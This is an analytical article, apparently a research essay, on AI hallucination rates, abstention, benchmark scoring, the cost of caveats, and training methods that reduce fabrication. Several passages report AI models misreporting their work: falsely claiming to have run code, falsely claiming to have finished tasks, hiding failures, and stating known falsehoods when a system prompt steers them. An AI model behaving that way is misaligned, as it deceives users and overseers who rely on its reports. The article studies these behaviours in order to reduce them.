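Those rankings are compatible. Fable 5 led because it answered more questions correctly, and the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model with few such questions can have a higher rate than another model and still give fewer wrong answers. Fable 5 also kept most of the improvement in reporting its own failures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

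Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, are the same model with different safeguards. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, the opposite of the change in Opus 4.8. Its net score of 57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, a difference within the error bars, and higher than every other Claude model's.

By the same calculation, the extra answers were right about half the time. A user who would rather get no answer than one that is as likely to be wrong as right has some reason to prefer Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the change and may not have intended it. Any reward that favours attempting a task could have this effect.

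Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 but did worse on Anthropic's measure of "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone towards the user. It was also less warm and less fun. If discouraging replies were simply a side effect of training a model to decline, they should have become rarer as abstentions fell. However, this is only one pair of models, and Mythos 5 was also the judge, so it was scoring its own replies as well as the newer model's.

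Mythos 5.1 improved on some other kinds of honesty and got worse on another, a difference that a single honesty score would miss. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, it falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models did, and it misrepresented files and users' requests less. But it was more willing to state things it knew to be false when a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) steered it that way. For instance, it would argue that the moon landing was faked after reasoning that the claim was false but fairly harmless.

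Anthropic also found a case in which a model may have recognised that it was making up a result. An early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two versions of its strategy. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it could not run code in that conversation. Anthropic's English descriptions of the model's activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". If the descriptions are accurate, the model had the information to avoid the false claim, and training could penalise such claims without making the model withhold anything it knows.

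Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. This might mean that replies had fewer caveats, or only that they were better organised. Anthropic's results on factual questions are more specific than this feedback, and they look very different from those of Google's latest models.

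### How Anthropic and Google changed places

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, even the best models got hardly more questions right than wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic was ahead because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did because their models were more accurate. Google then took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the model was more accurate. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero.

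By March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56 per cent. Together with its net score of 13, this implies the model got roughly 40 per cent of the questions wrong and declined very few. It led the table largely because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, though it guessed at almost all the others.

The model with the highest accuracy and the model with the lowest hallucination rate usually came from different companies. In April, Artificial Analysis measured the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the lowest hallucination rate, 17 per cent, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

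The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. These are closer to everyday use than questions about obscure facts, but users can flag only the errors they notice. If the flagged replies came from an older model, the test would also favour the new one, because the conversations were selected for the older model's failures. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in its test of unavailable tools. It built that test from cases in which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so Opus 4.6 looks worse than it otherwise would.

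Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, so comparisons with earlier results understate how much models have improved. The company keeps some questions private to guard against memorised answers. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so large-scale memorising of the public questions is unlikely to explain the gains.

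On the revised test, Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12 per cent. It declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent or so. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent (12 of the 21 per cent it did not answer correctly), which makes the most accurate model on the list sound alarmingly unreliable.

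Google's models now have the lowest hallucination rates. When Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on AA-Omniscience at its launch on 28 October, before Fable 5.2 came out. Argon and the medium-effort setting of Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4 per cent.

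We can estimate what that low rate cost in correct answers. If c is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the net score is

$$N = c - h\,(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{N+h}{1+h}$$

Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score on medium effort is at most 64. With h at 4 per cent, its accuracy is at most about 66 per cent, allowing for rounding.

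| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, original questions | 56% | roughly 40% | very few |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised questions | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), revised questions | 66% or less | 4% or less | 32% or more |

Both newer models give far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro. Fable 5.2's wrong-answer rate is about 28 points lower and its correct-answer rate about 23 points higher, so most of its advantage comes from knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro already guessed at nearly everything, so more guessing can't explain the difference. Carbon's advantage comes mostly from declining to answer, since its wrong-answer rate is at least 36 points lower but its correct-answer rate is at most about 10 points higher. These splits are rough because the questions changed. Knowledge would account for more of Carbon's advantage if Gemini 3 Pro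 had also taken the harder test.

Abstaining can score better than guessing when the penalty for errors is high. At a penalty of 3 points for an error, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43, and Carbon would beat it with an accuracy of just 50 per cent. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and would score higher by declining every question. These calculations assume that neither model becomes more cautious when told the penalty, although the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did.

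The same distinction applies among Anthropic's releases. Opus 4.8 reduced errors mostly by abstaining more often, while Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 led on net score mostly because they knew more. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, and about half of its additional answers were wrong. Anthropic led the first AA-Omniscience ranking because its models hallucinated less. A year later, it leads on accuracy, and Google has the most cautious models.

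Developers now have a direct incentive to train models to abstain when they don't know an answer, as well as to know more. Kalai and colleagues complained that prominent leaderboards gave no credit for "I don't know". Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking gives a weight of 10 per cent to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucinations.

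This combination could reward a very accurate model for declining questions it would answer correctly. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, a model with Fable 5.2's results scores 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in all. If it declined 1% of all questions, each of which it now answers correctly, it would score 7.8 and 2.27, for a slightly higher total of 10.07. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would remove this reward and still penalise every wrong guess.

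## What hedging and length cost in tokens, money and usefulness

Caveats are only part of what makes a reply long. Many models now write out their reasoning, which developers usually hide, before giving an answer that may include caveats or remarks about the model's own honesty. Customers pay for all of this text, and readers wait for the reasoning before they can read the answer. Most published token counts don't separate these parts, so a model that "uses more tokens" may be reasoning longer, explaining more or adding caveats.

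### What a token count includes

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that most recent closed models don't reveal their raw reasoning. Customers see only the answer and a summary that a smaller model has written. Since companies bill for the reasoning and the answer together, Nous Research used the total as a rough measure of how much a model had reasoned.

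Artificial Analysis also counts reasoning as output tokens, whether or not customers can read it, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. When it breaks down the cost of a task by token type, it separates reasoning from the answer but counts caveats as part of the answer.

Reasoning can easily use more tokens than the rest of a response. According to a 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, used 7 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' set of tests, while o4-mini with high reasoning used 72 million. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the developer Simon Willison asked that model at its highest effort setting to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The reply took 17,167 output tokens and cost 43 cents, as much as 286 caveats of sixty tokens each.

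Hidden reasoning also takes time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the wait before the first word of the answer was 3 seconds at low effort, 37 seconds at high effort and 200 seconds at maximum effort. Between the high and maximum settings, Astra's token use roughly doubled and its score on the company's Intelligence Index rose from 55 to 57.

The token total for this index is also a poor measure of caveats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives about 60 per cent of the current version's weight to tasks in which the model works as an agent, such as repairing software or carrying out office workflows. AA-Omniscience contributes 3,000 short factual questions. If Astra added sixty tokens of caveats to each of those answers, readers would notice, but its total would rise by only 180,000 tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the 54.3 million it used on the whole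 index at maximum effort.

### The price of sixty tokens

The guess about the library in Marrowby came with about sixty tokens of caveats. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8 at its release, so those caveats would have cost $0.0015 per answer, or $15,000 over ten million answers. The next table repeats the calculation with the Fable 5.2 price from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the median price that Artificial Analysis gives for models comparable to GPT-6 Astra.

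| Model | Price per million output tokens | One caveat | Ten million caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 at launch | $25 | $0.0015 | $15,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $0.0024 | $24,000 |
| Median of comparable models | $10 | $0.0006 | $6,000 |

A 60-token caveat makes a 200-token answer 30 per cent longer. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the caveat adds less than 3 per cent to the output bill, but the reader still has 30 per cent more to read. A company that watches only its token bill could therefore overlook caveats that annoy its users.

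Sixty tokens are about 45 words, which take roughly 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If all ten million readers read their caveat, they spend about 31,000 hours on it. Even at $10 an hour, that time is worth over $300,000, about twenty times what the tokens cost on Opus 4.8. Many readers will save that time by skipping the caveat, but they will also miss its warning.

Long conversations add a second charge. A model doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so the application normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message, and the developer pays for it as input. If each of n replies contains a caveat of c tokens, the number of caveat tokens billed again as input is

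$$c \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If a model adds a 60-token caveat to each of twenty replies in a conversation, it writes 1,200 tokens of caveats, and the application sends 11,400 tokens of them back as part of the conversation history. On Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, the caveats cost 4.8 cents to write and 9.1 cents to send back. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on this model, so the total cost of sending the caveats back exceeds the cost of writing them after the eleventh reply.

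Developers can avoid most of this cost by caching, which means storing the earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process it from scratch. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read cached text, so reading all 11,400 tokens from the cache would cost about 0.2 cents, plus a charge for storing them. Money is therefore a fairly weak argument against caveats. It matters to a company serving millions of short answers, but the time readers spend on caveats matters more.

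### Do models with fewer errors use more tokens?

If models avoided errors by writing more, we would expect token use to rise as hallucinations fell. Artificial Analysis measured both for two pairs of models in September 2026.

| Change | Output tokens | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | About 1.7 times as many | 63.6% → 72.6% | 65.4% → 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Fewer | 92% → 51% | Up 4 points |

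Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 used many more tokens than its predecessor and attempted more AA-Omniscience questions. Wrong answers rose from about 22 to 24 per cent of all questions, and correct answers also rose by about 2 points, so the net score stayed the same.

Astra made fewer errors while writing less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) doesn't give Astra's accuracy, but since accuracy rose while the hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent, the number of wrong answers must have dropped by more than 40 per cent. Astra's tokens of every kind cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Astra cost only about 60 per cent more per task, which implies that it used roughly a third fewer tokens, weighted by price. It matched Fable 5.1's overall score with 27,000 output tokens per task instead of 78,000.

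So errors can fall sharply without the model using more tokens. But comparing releases can't isolate how anti-hallucination training affects length. The token counts also cover the whole index, while the errors come from one test, so a model could use fewer tokens overall by reasoning less on programming tasks and still write longer factual answers.

The effort setting can change token use more than the choice of model does. Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million output tokens on the index at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum effort, about eleven times as many. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to know which effort settings the testers used.

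Figures from different dates are also hard to compare. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $3.76 per task and a score of 66 for Fable 5.1. Eight days later, it reported $7.63 and 53 for the same model at the same effort, so the test must have changed. It has also changed how it calculates the average cost of a task. In June, it divided total cost and total tokens by the number of tasks, but it now weights each test by its share of the index, which gives the long agent tasks more influence.

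Artificial Analysis has started to measure something closer to what people complain about in caveats. Its *Comparison of Models* scores filler language and truthfulness separately, and the truthfulness score covers acknowledging uncertainty. If the models that acknowledge uncertainty most also use the most filler, that would support the idea that the two habits go together. But the scores are percentile ranks, so they show which models use more filler but don't give the number of filler tokens.

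### Telling a model to be brief

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, that telling models to keep answers short can increase fabrication. Developers might give this instruction to save readers the time that caveats take.

The test questions took for granted false stories from satirical websites and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement, and attributed this to *Le Monde*. To pass, the model needed to point out that the story was false.

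The researchers tested 17 models under two kinds of standing instructions, one only to answer users' questions and the other to answer them briefly. They worded each kind in several ways so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase, and three language models voted on whether each answer passed. Asking for brevity made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models, and lowered scores by up to 20 per cent.

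*That is all*, a repost of a news report, gives figures for two of the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted the false stories 84 per cent of the time under neutral instructions and 64 per cent when told to be brief, so its failure rate more than doubled, from 16 to 36 per cent. GPT-4o's rate of resisting them fell from 74 to 63 per cent.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that models told to be brief fail to correct mistaken questions because a correction takes more words than an answer. The model must then choose between a short false answer and appearing unhelpful. But a correction can be as short as "No such plan exists." The request for brevity may instead cause the failures by implying that the question has a short answer. Adding "or say that the question is mistaken" to the request would test this. If the failures disappeared, the model already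 had enough words available to correct the question.

The experiment is still good evidence against crude limits on length, at least for models from early 2025. It doesn't show that honesty markers or self-description prevent errors. The useful words in these answers were about the supposed Italian plan, and a model could leave out "I want to be upfront" and still reject the story. Telling models to cut remarks about themselves would test those phrases much more directly than telling them to shorten the whole answer.

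### Long answers when the model is unsure

Comparing answers to different questions gives the opposite impression. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), longer answers were mostly less accurate.

The researchers gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words, such as the size of a dataset described in a paper. Every prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, ideally a single phrase. They counted answers longer than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers to 50 per cent of the questions about books and film scripts, a figure the paper quotes prominently, but its average across the five question sets was 29 per cent.

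Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy by how much of the correct answer appeared in the reply. This method favours long replies, since a model that lists several possibilities has more chances to include the right words. Verbose answers still scored lower in 63 of 70 combinations of model and question set.

| Questions | Concise answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 62.8 | 42.4 |
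| Several long documents (LongBench) | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| One fact among 30 documents (NQ30) | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.8 | 53.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were less certain when they wrote longer answers. They measured uncertainty from token probabilities in open models and by comparing several answers to the same question in a closed one. Their explanation is that a confident model gives a high probability to a word from the answer as its first token, but when a model is uncertain, no informative word stands out, so it may begin by repeating part of the question. It then has to keep writing to finish the sentence.

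This would produce wordy answers without any reward for honesty, so it offers an explanation for verbosity other than anti-hallucination training. But it explains a different kind of verbosity from paragraphs about the model's limits. The researchers sorted the wordy answers into vague ones ("It is very large", about a dataset), repeated questions, lists of guesses ("Pig, donkey, rabbit", about a costume), extra details and unnecessary formatting. The results also don't show that adding words makes an answer worse, because a hard question could cause both the extra words and the error.

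This study and the Phare experiment don't contradict each other, because length can be a sign that a model is struggling, while a rule against length can still prevent it from correcting a mistake. Doctors' appointments may run longest for the patients who recover least, but it wouldn't follow that shorter appointments would improve their health. Zhang and colleagues used length as a warning sign and passed any verbose answer to a stronger model. On the questions about scientific papers, 64 per cent of answers were verbose with a small Mistral model and 32 per cent with GPT-4o, compared with 17 per cent when the two were combined.

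### Short sentences can be hard to read

The figure of 11 seconds assumes that a caveat is easy to read, but text by recent models isn't always easy to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that human readers had found difficult in earlier experiments. These included long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), relative clauses without "that", long gaps between related words, rare word combinations, and verbs for living things applied to non-living things (a conversation "is eating its own tail").

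One study compared 120 chats, 45 programming sessions and 980 essays from 14 models with film subtitles, posts on question-and-answer websites and essays by students. All nine of the more advanced models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally describe living things. In chats, most of these nine models also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than people did.

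People might write the same way if they were discussing the same things, so Clark and colleagues also had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, which suggests that the models had plainer alternatives. Translation tends to smooth out any text, so some decline was likely anyway. But text from the Llama models changed much less, and within the Olmo family the change was larger for the chat model than for the base model and largest for the reasoning model. These differences suggest that later training is a cause.

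Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming rewards models for packing information into few tokens, without checking that the result is readable. To see whether this could change a model's grammar, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured data into English sentences, and penalised length. When there was no penalty for drifting from the original model, it left out "that" over 98 per cent of the time in sentences that could be written with or without it, at every strength of length penalty. It also dropped "that" from constructions it hadn't seen in training, but it came to prefer the shorter form in only one of four unrelated constructions.

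The training task was very simple, so it isn't strong evidence about how Claude or ChatGPT came to write as they do. But it does show a risk in using a general length penalty to remove caveats. The model could shorten its text by dropping small words that help the reader, while keeping the caveats. That would save the cost of a few tokens, but the text might take just as long to read.

Models seem able to become more capable without writing more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these constructions, with a clear difference in eight. Clark and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the texts, so they can't say how much time readers lost or whether Opus 5.5 is easier to understand.

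### What readers do with a hedge

A caveat is worth the extra words if it stops people from relying on false answers, and some evidence suggests that hedges can do this. In an experiment published in 2024 by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

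So the words "I'm not sure" can be useful even though they describe the model rather than the subject. This is a reason not to remove every first-person remark from a reply. But the effective phrase was only a few words long and stated doubt directly, so this result doesn't support adding phrases like "honest caveat" or "I have tried to be careful here".

Longer explanations can make people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length doesn't make the answers more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), where they asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved,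 and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When a model surrounds a guess with caveats, the doubts should make the reader more careful, but the extra length may make the answer look thorough. A short hedge avoids this problem. If a model writes "Probably 1923" only when it is unsure, the word "probably" gives the reader the useful part of the warning.

Suppose, as a made-up example, one answer in ten is wrong, and a warning on every answer leads readers to catch a fifth of the errors they would otherwise have accepted. They then catch one error for every 50 answers. If each warning takes 11 seconds to read, they spend about nine minutes reading warnings for each error they catch. A one-word hedge takes about a quarter of a second to read, so if it worked as well, they would spend less than 13 seconds per error.

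Spending nine minutes reading warnings is worthwhile when the answer is a medical dose, but probably not when it is the opening date of a library. Readers must also spend time checking the answers they doubt, which may well take longer than reading the warnings. Putting warnings only on doubtful answers would reduce both reading and checking time, provided the model can tell which answers are doubtful.

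None of these experiments isolates the effect of the extra words in a caveat. Kim and colleagues changed how a system expressed doubt, Steyvers and colleagues changed explanations, and Giskard changed the length of whole answers. To isolate it, researchers could show people the same answer with no hedge, with "probably", with a full caveat, and with a full caveat plus an honesty marker. They would record how often people accepted right and wrong answers and how long people took. Another group would need to see the answer with "probably" and sixty tokens of ordinary background information, so that researchers could tell whether people were responding to the caveat or just to a longer reply.

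## Training methods that cut fabrication without adding words

A short hedge can warn readers while adding little reading time, so developers could save readers time by training models to state doubt briefly or to keep it out of the answer. They could also penalise length directly or tell the model to stop adding caveats. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies but have seldom measured fabrication and length together.

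### Confidence as a number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to follow each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With a 30 per cent chance, the best q is 0.3 and the expected reward is 0.09. Claiming 90 per cent confidence would lower it to −0.27. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

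The reward doesn't train the model to abstain, because an "I don't know" with zero confidence counts as a wrong answer and earns 0, which is never more than p². Developers can instead have an application withhold answers below a confidence threshold, which they can change without retraining the model.

Other ways of scoring confidence can reward wrong answers. If the penalty is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, a model that is less than about 65 per cent sure gets a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy task with five options, a model trained this way did so almost every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the squared gap was right 34 per cent of the time. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on real questions, but removing the first c from the reward, so that only calibration counted, did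 cause a collapse there. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, much like the hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated but never correct.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training examples so that the model would be unsure of some answers. The table compares their reward with ordinary training and with an abstention reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. The researchers told the model trained with the abstention reward to answer every test question, so its row doesn't show how often it would decline.

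| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and abstention | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large. The method also worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 after ordinary training.

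These models also wrote an analysis of their own uncertainty before stating their confidence as a number, which made their responses longer. On HotpotQA, responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. When the researchers told the same model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, and its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, still well below the 0.37 after ordinary training.

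Responses grew longer during training, which Damani and colleagues attribute to better reasoning about uncertainty. This is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding calibration can coincide with more self-description. But the prompt asked for the analysis and part of the reward depended on including it, so we can't conclude that the model would have produced it without them.

Much of the analysis may also be unnecessary. The researchers trained separate models to predict whether an answer was right, some on responses with the analysis and others on ordinary responses. The analysis helped small predictors, but a predictor with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it. In mathematics, the analyses were mostly generic and rarely mentioned specific steps of the solution.

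### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

Luo and colleagues got weaker results from the all-or-nothing factual reward than the original tests did. In their own method, models label doubtful steps in the reasoning and then leave most of that material out of the answer.

The training examples came from the models' own reasoning. A checker scored each step by the share of its claims that web searches supported, and steps below a cutoff got the label "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, removing or toning down anything that came from those steps and adding nothing. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 68 to 80 per cent. The model learned by imitation to produce both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. The two smaller models in the table then had a second stage of training, in which a larger model guided them token by token.

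| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Change in answer length | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 66.1 | −56% | −13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 70.6 | −63% | −12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 73.1 | −61% | −3% |

All three models scored higher on F1, which measures correct detail as well as precision, and their answers were less than half as long. The models also took 21 to 37 per cent less time to answer.

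The researchers also changed some of the labels to see whether the model used them. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. In this case, expressing more doubt shortened the answer, whereas people complain that Claude's answers get longer when it expresses doubt.

However, F1 gives no extra credit for correct claims beyond the expected number, so the shorter answers may have lost correct details without losing points. Luo and colleagues also didn't count hedges. "Toning down" a claim could mean putting "possibly" in front of it, and a model that imitates such answers might learn to hedge the claims it keeps.

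### A separate report of shortcomings

Some admissions, such as that the model skipped a test, should be visible to the user or developer. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced "confessions", in which the model reports its shortcomings after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a failure doesn't lower the reward for the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions had a low false-negative rate, meaning they seldom missed misbehaviour. That rate doesn't measure false alarms.

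Confessions put the extra words in a report outside the answer, so the total number of tokens goes up. An application could hide the report or show it only when it contains something important. A reader who asked when a library opened would see only the date, while a developer could still learn that the model had guessed it.

The habit of confessing could spread to the main answer, since the same parameters produce both. OpenAI saw something similar when a reward meant for one personality made ChatGPT mention goblins in ordinary conversations. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training an adapter to write the honest report. The adapter is a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

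Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how often models report their failures after training that rewards only correct solutions. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression that reaches a target. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B by imitation to report its failures, then applied reinforcement learning with that reward. They repeated the second stage 20 times with different random choices. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

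Very small differences were enough to cause this. With the same random seed and data, the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 per cent depending only on how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects rounding.

The result also applies to phrases unrelated to failure. The researchers put "Thanks for the question" in the imitation examples without any rule about when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

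The phrase "honest caveat" could spread in the same way. If it appeared in a model's imitation examples and no reward controlled it, it might become common in one training run and disappear in another, even with identical rewards. Chance alone could then explain a difference between two releases.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also discourage a model from admitting failure, because the penalty for a failed solution also falls on the honest report of it. Feng and colleagues found that this shared penalty worked against reporting in all 517 groups of responses where it applied. Shielding the report from the penalty raised admissions by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger tests didn't show that shielding made results more consistent across runs.

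The more successful remedy penalised drift from the original model, but only on failed solutions in the correct format. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and failures left unmentioned fell from 21 to 2 per cent. The model also solved about 7 percentage points more problems. The smaller models became more consistent too, but solved fewer problems. Rewarding admissions of failure directly can also work, as long as the model still makes some.

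### Penalties on length and style

Penalizing each token seems the most direct way to remove caveats. Suppose a ternary reward also subtracted 0.001 per token. The sixty tokens of caveats around the date 1923 would lower the reward by 0.06, but "probably" would lower it by only about 0.001. A penalty this small would favour short hedges over long ones without much effect on whether the model answers or abstains.

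Length penalties in published experiments usually have a purpose other than reducing fabrication. *How2Everything* (2026) trains models to write how-to instructions and adds a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. With this reward, Qwen3-8B wrote 97 tokens on average and scored 48.6. In a preliminary run without it, the model wrote 149 tokens and scored 67.0. *How2Everything* calls the extra length verbosity hacking, but some of those tokens may have contained useful steps. It's impossible to tell from the scores, because they come from the same kind of grading that rewarded the longer answers.

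A penalty meant to remove caveats should count only the tokens in the answer, because penalising reasoning tokens too may remove reasoning that helps the model get the answer right. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning made both reasoning and answers much longer, and the model failed about 2 per cent more often on criteria that told it not to hallucinate. The researchers then penalised reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens. The reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy fell from 24.6 to 20.9 per cent.

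Penalising false claims as a share of all claims again encourages padding, because adding true claims lowers the share. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper about a medical model, describes padding as a way to game such penalties. It also makes the penalty depend on how well the response does its main task, presumably so that a model that can't yet do the task doesn't learn to say very little.

A grader with the full source text can check for omissions as well as fabrications. *KuaFu* (2026) used such a grader to train a model that answers questions about long records of users' behaviour. Fabrication fell from 33.5 to 4.5 per cent, and completeness stayed at about 91.5 per cent, with only a small increase in missed or incomplete answers. So the model didn't avoid errors simply by refusing to answer. But most questions to a chatbot don't come with a document that contains everything a good answer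 should include.

Developers can also try to remove the preference for length from the grader. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal description of a reply into two parts. It calculates the score from one part and is meant to confine irrelevant features, such as length or flattery, to the other. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the irrelevant part, while training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail.

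Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM's scores depended less on length and flattery, and that models trained with it performed better. CausalRM's advantage is that nobody has to list the unwanted features in advance. But the part used for scoring still has to predict which replies people chose. If people tend to pick longer replies, length helps predict their choices, and nothing in the preference data identifies it as irrelevant. The method limits how much information this part can hold, which may remove a weak preference for length more easily than a strong one.

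### When a length penalty makes a model surer

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and with quality. If a developer stops a model from gaining reward through one of these features, the model may learn to rely more on another during reinforcement learning.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an open reward model and subtracted λ points from its score for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each value of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one. Confidence ranking is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one; random ranking would give 0.5.

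| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranking | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

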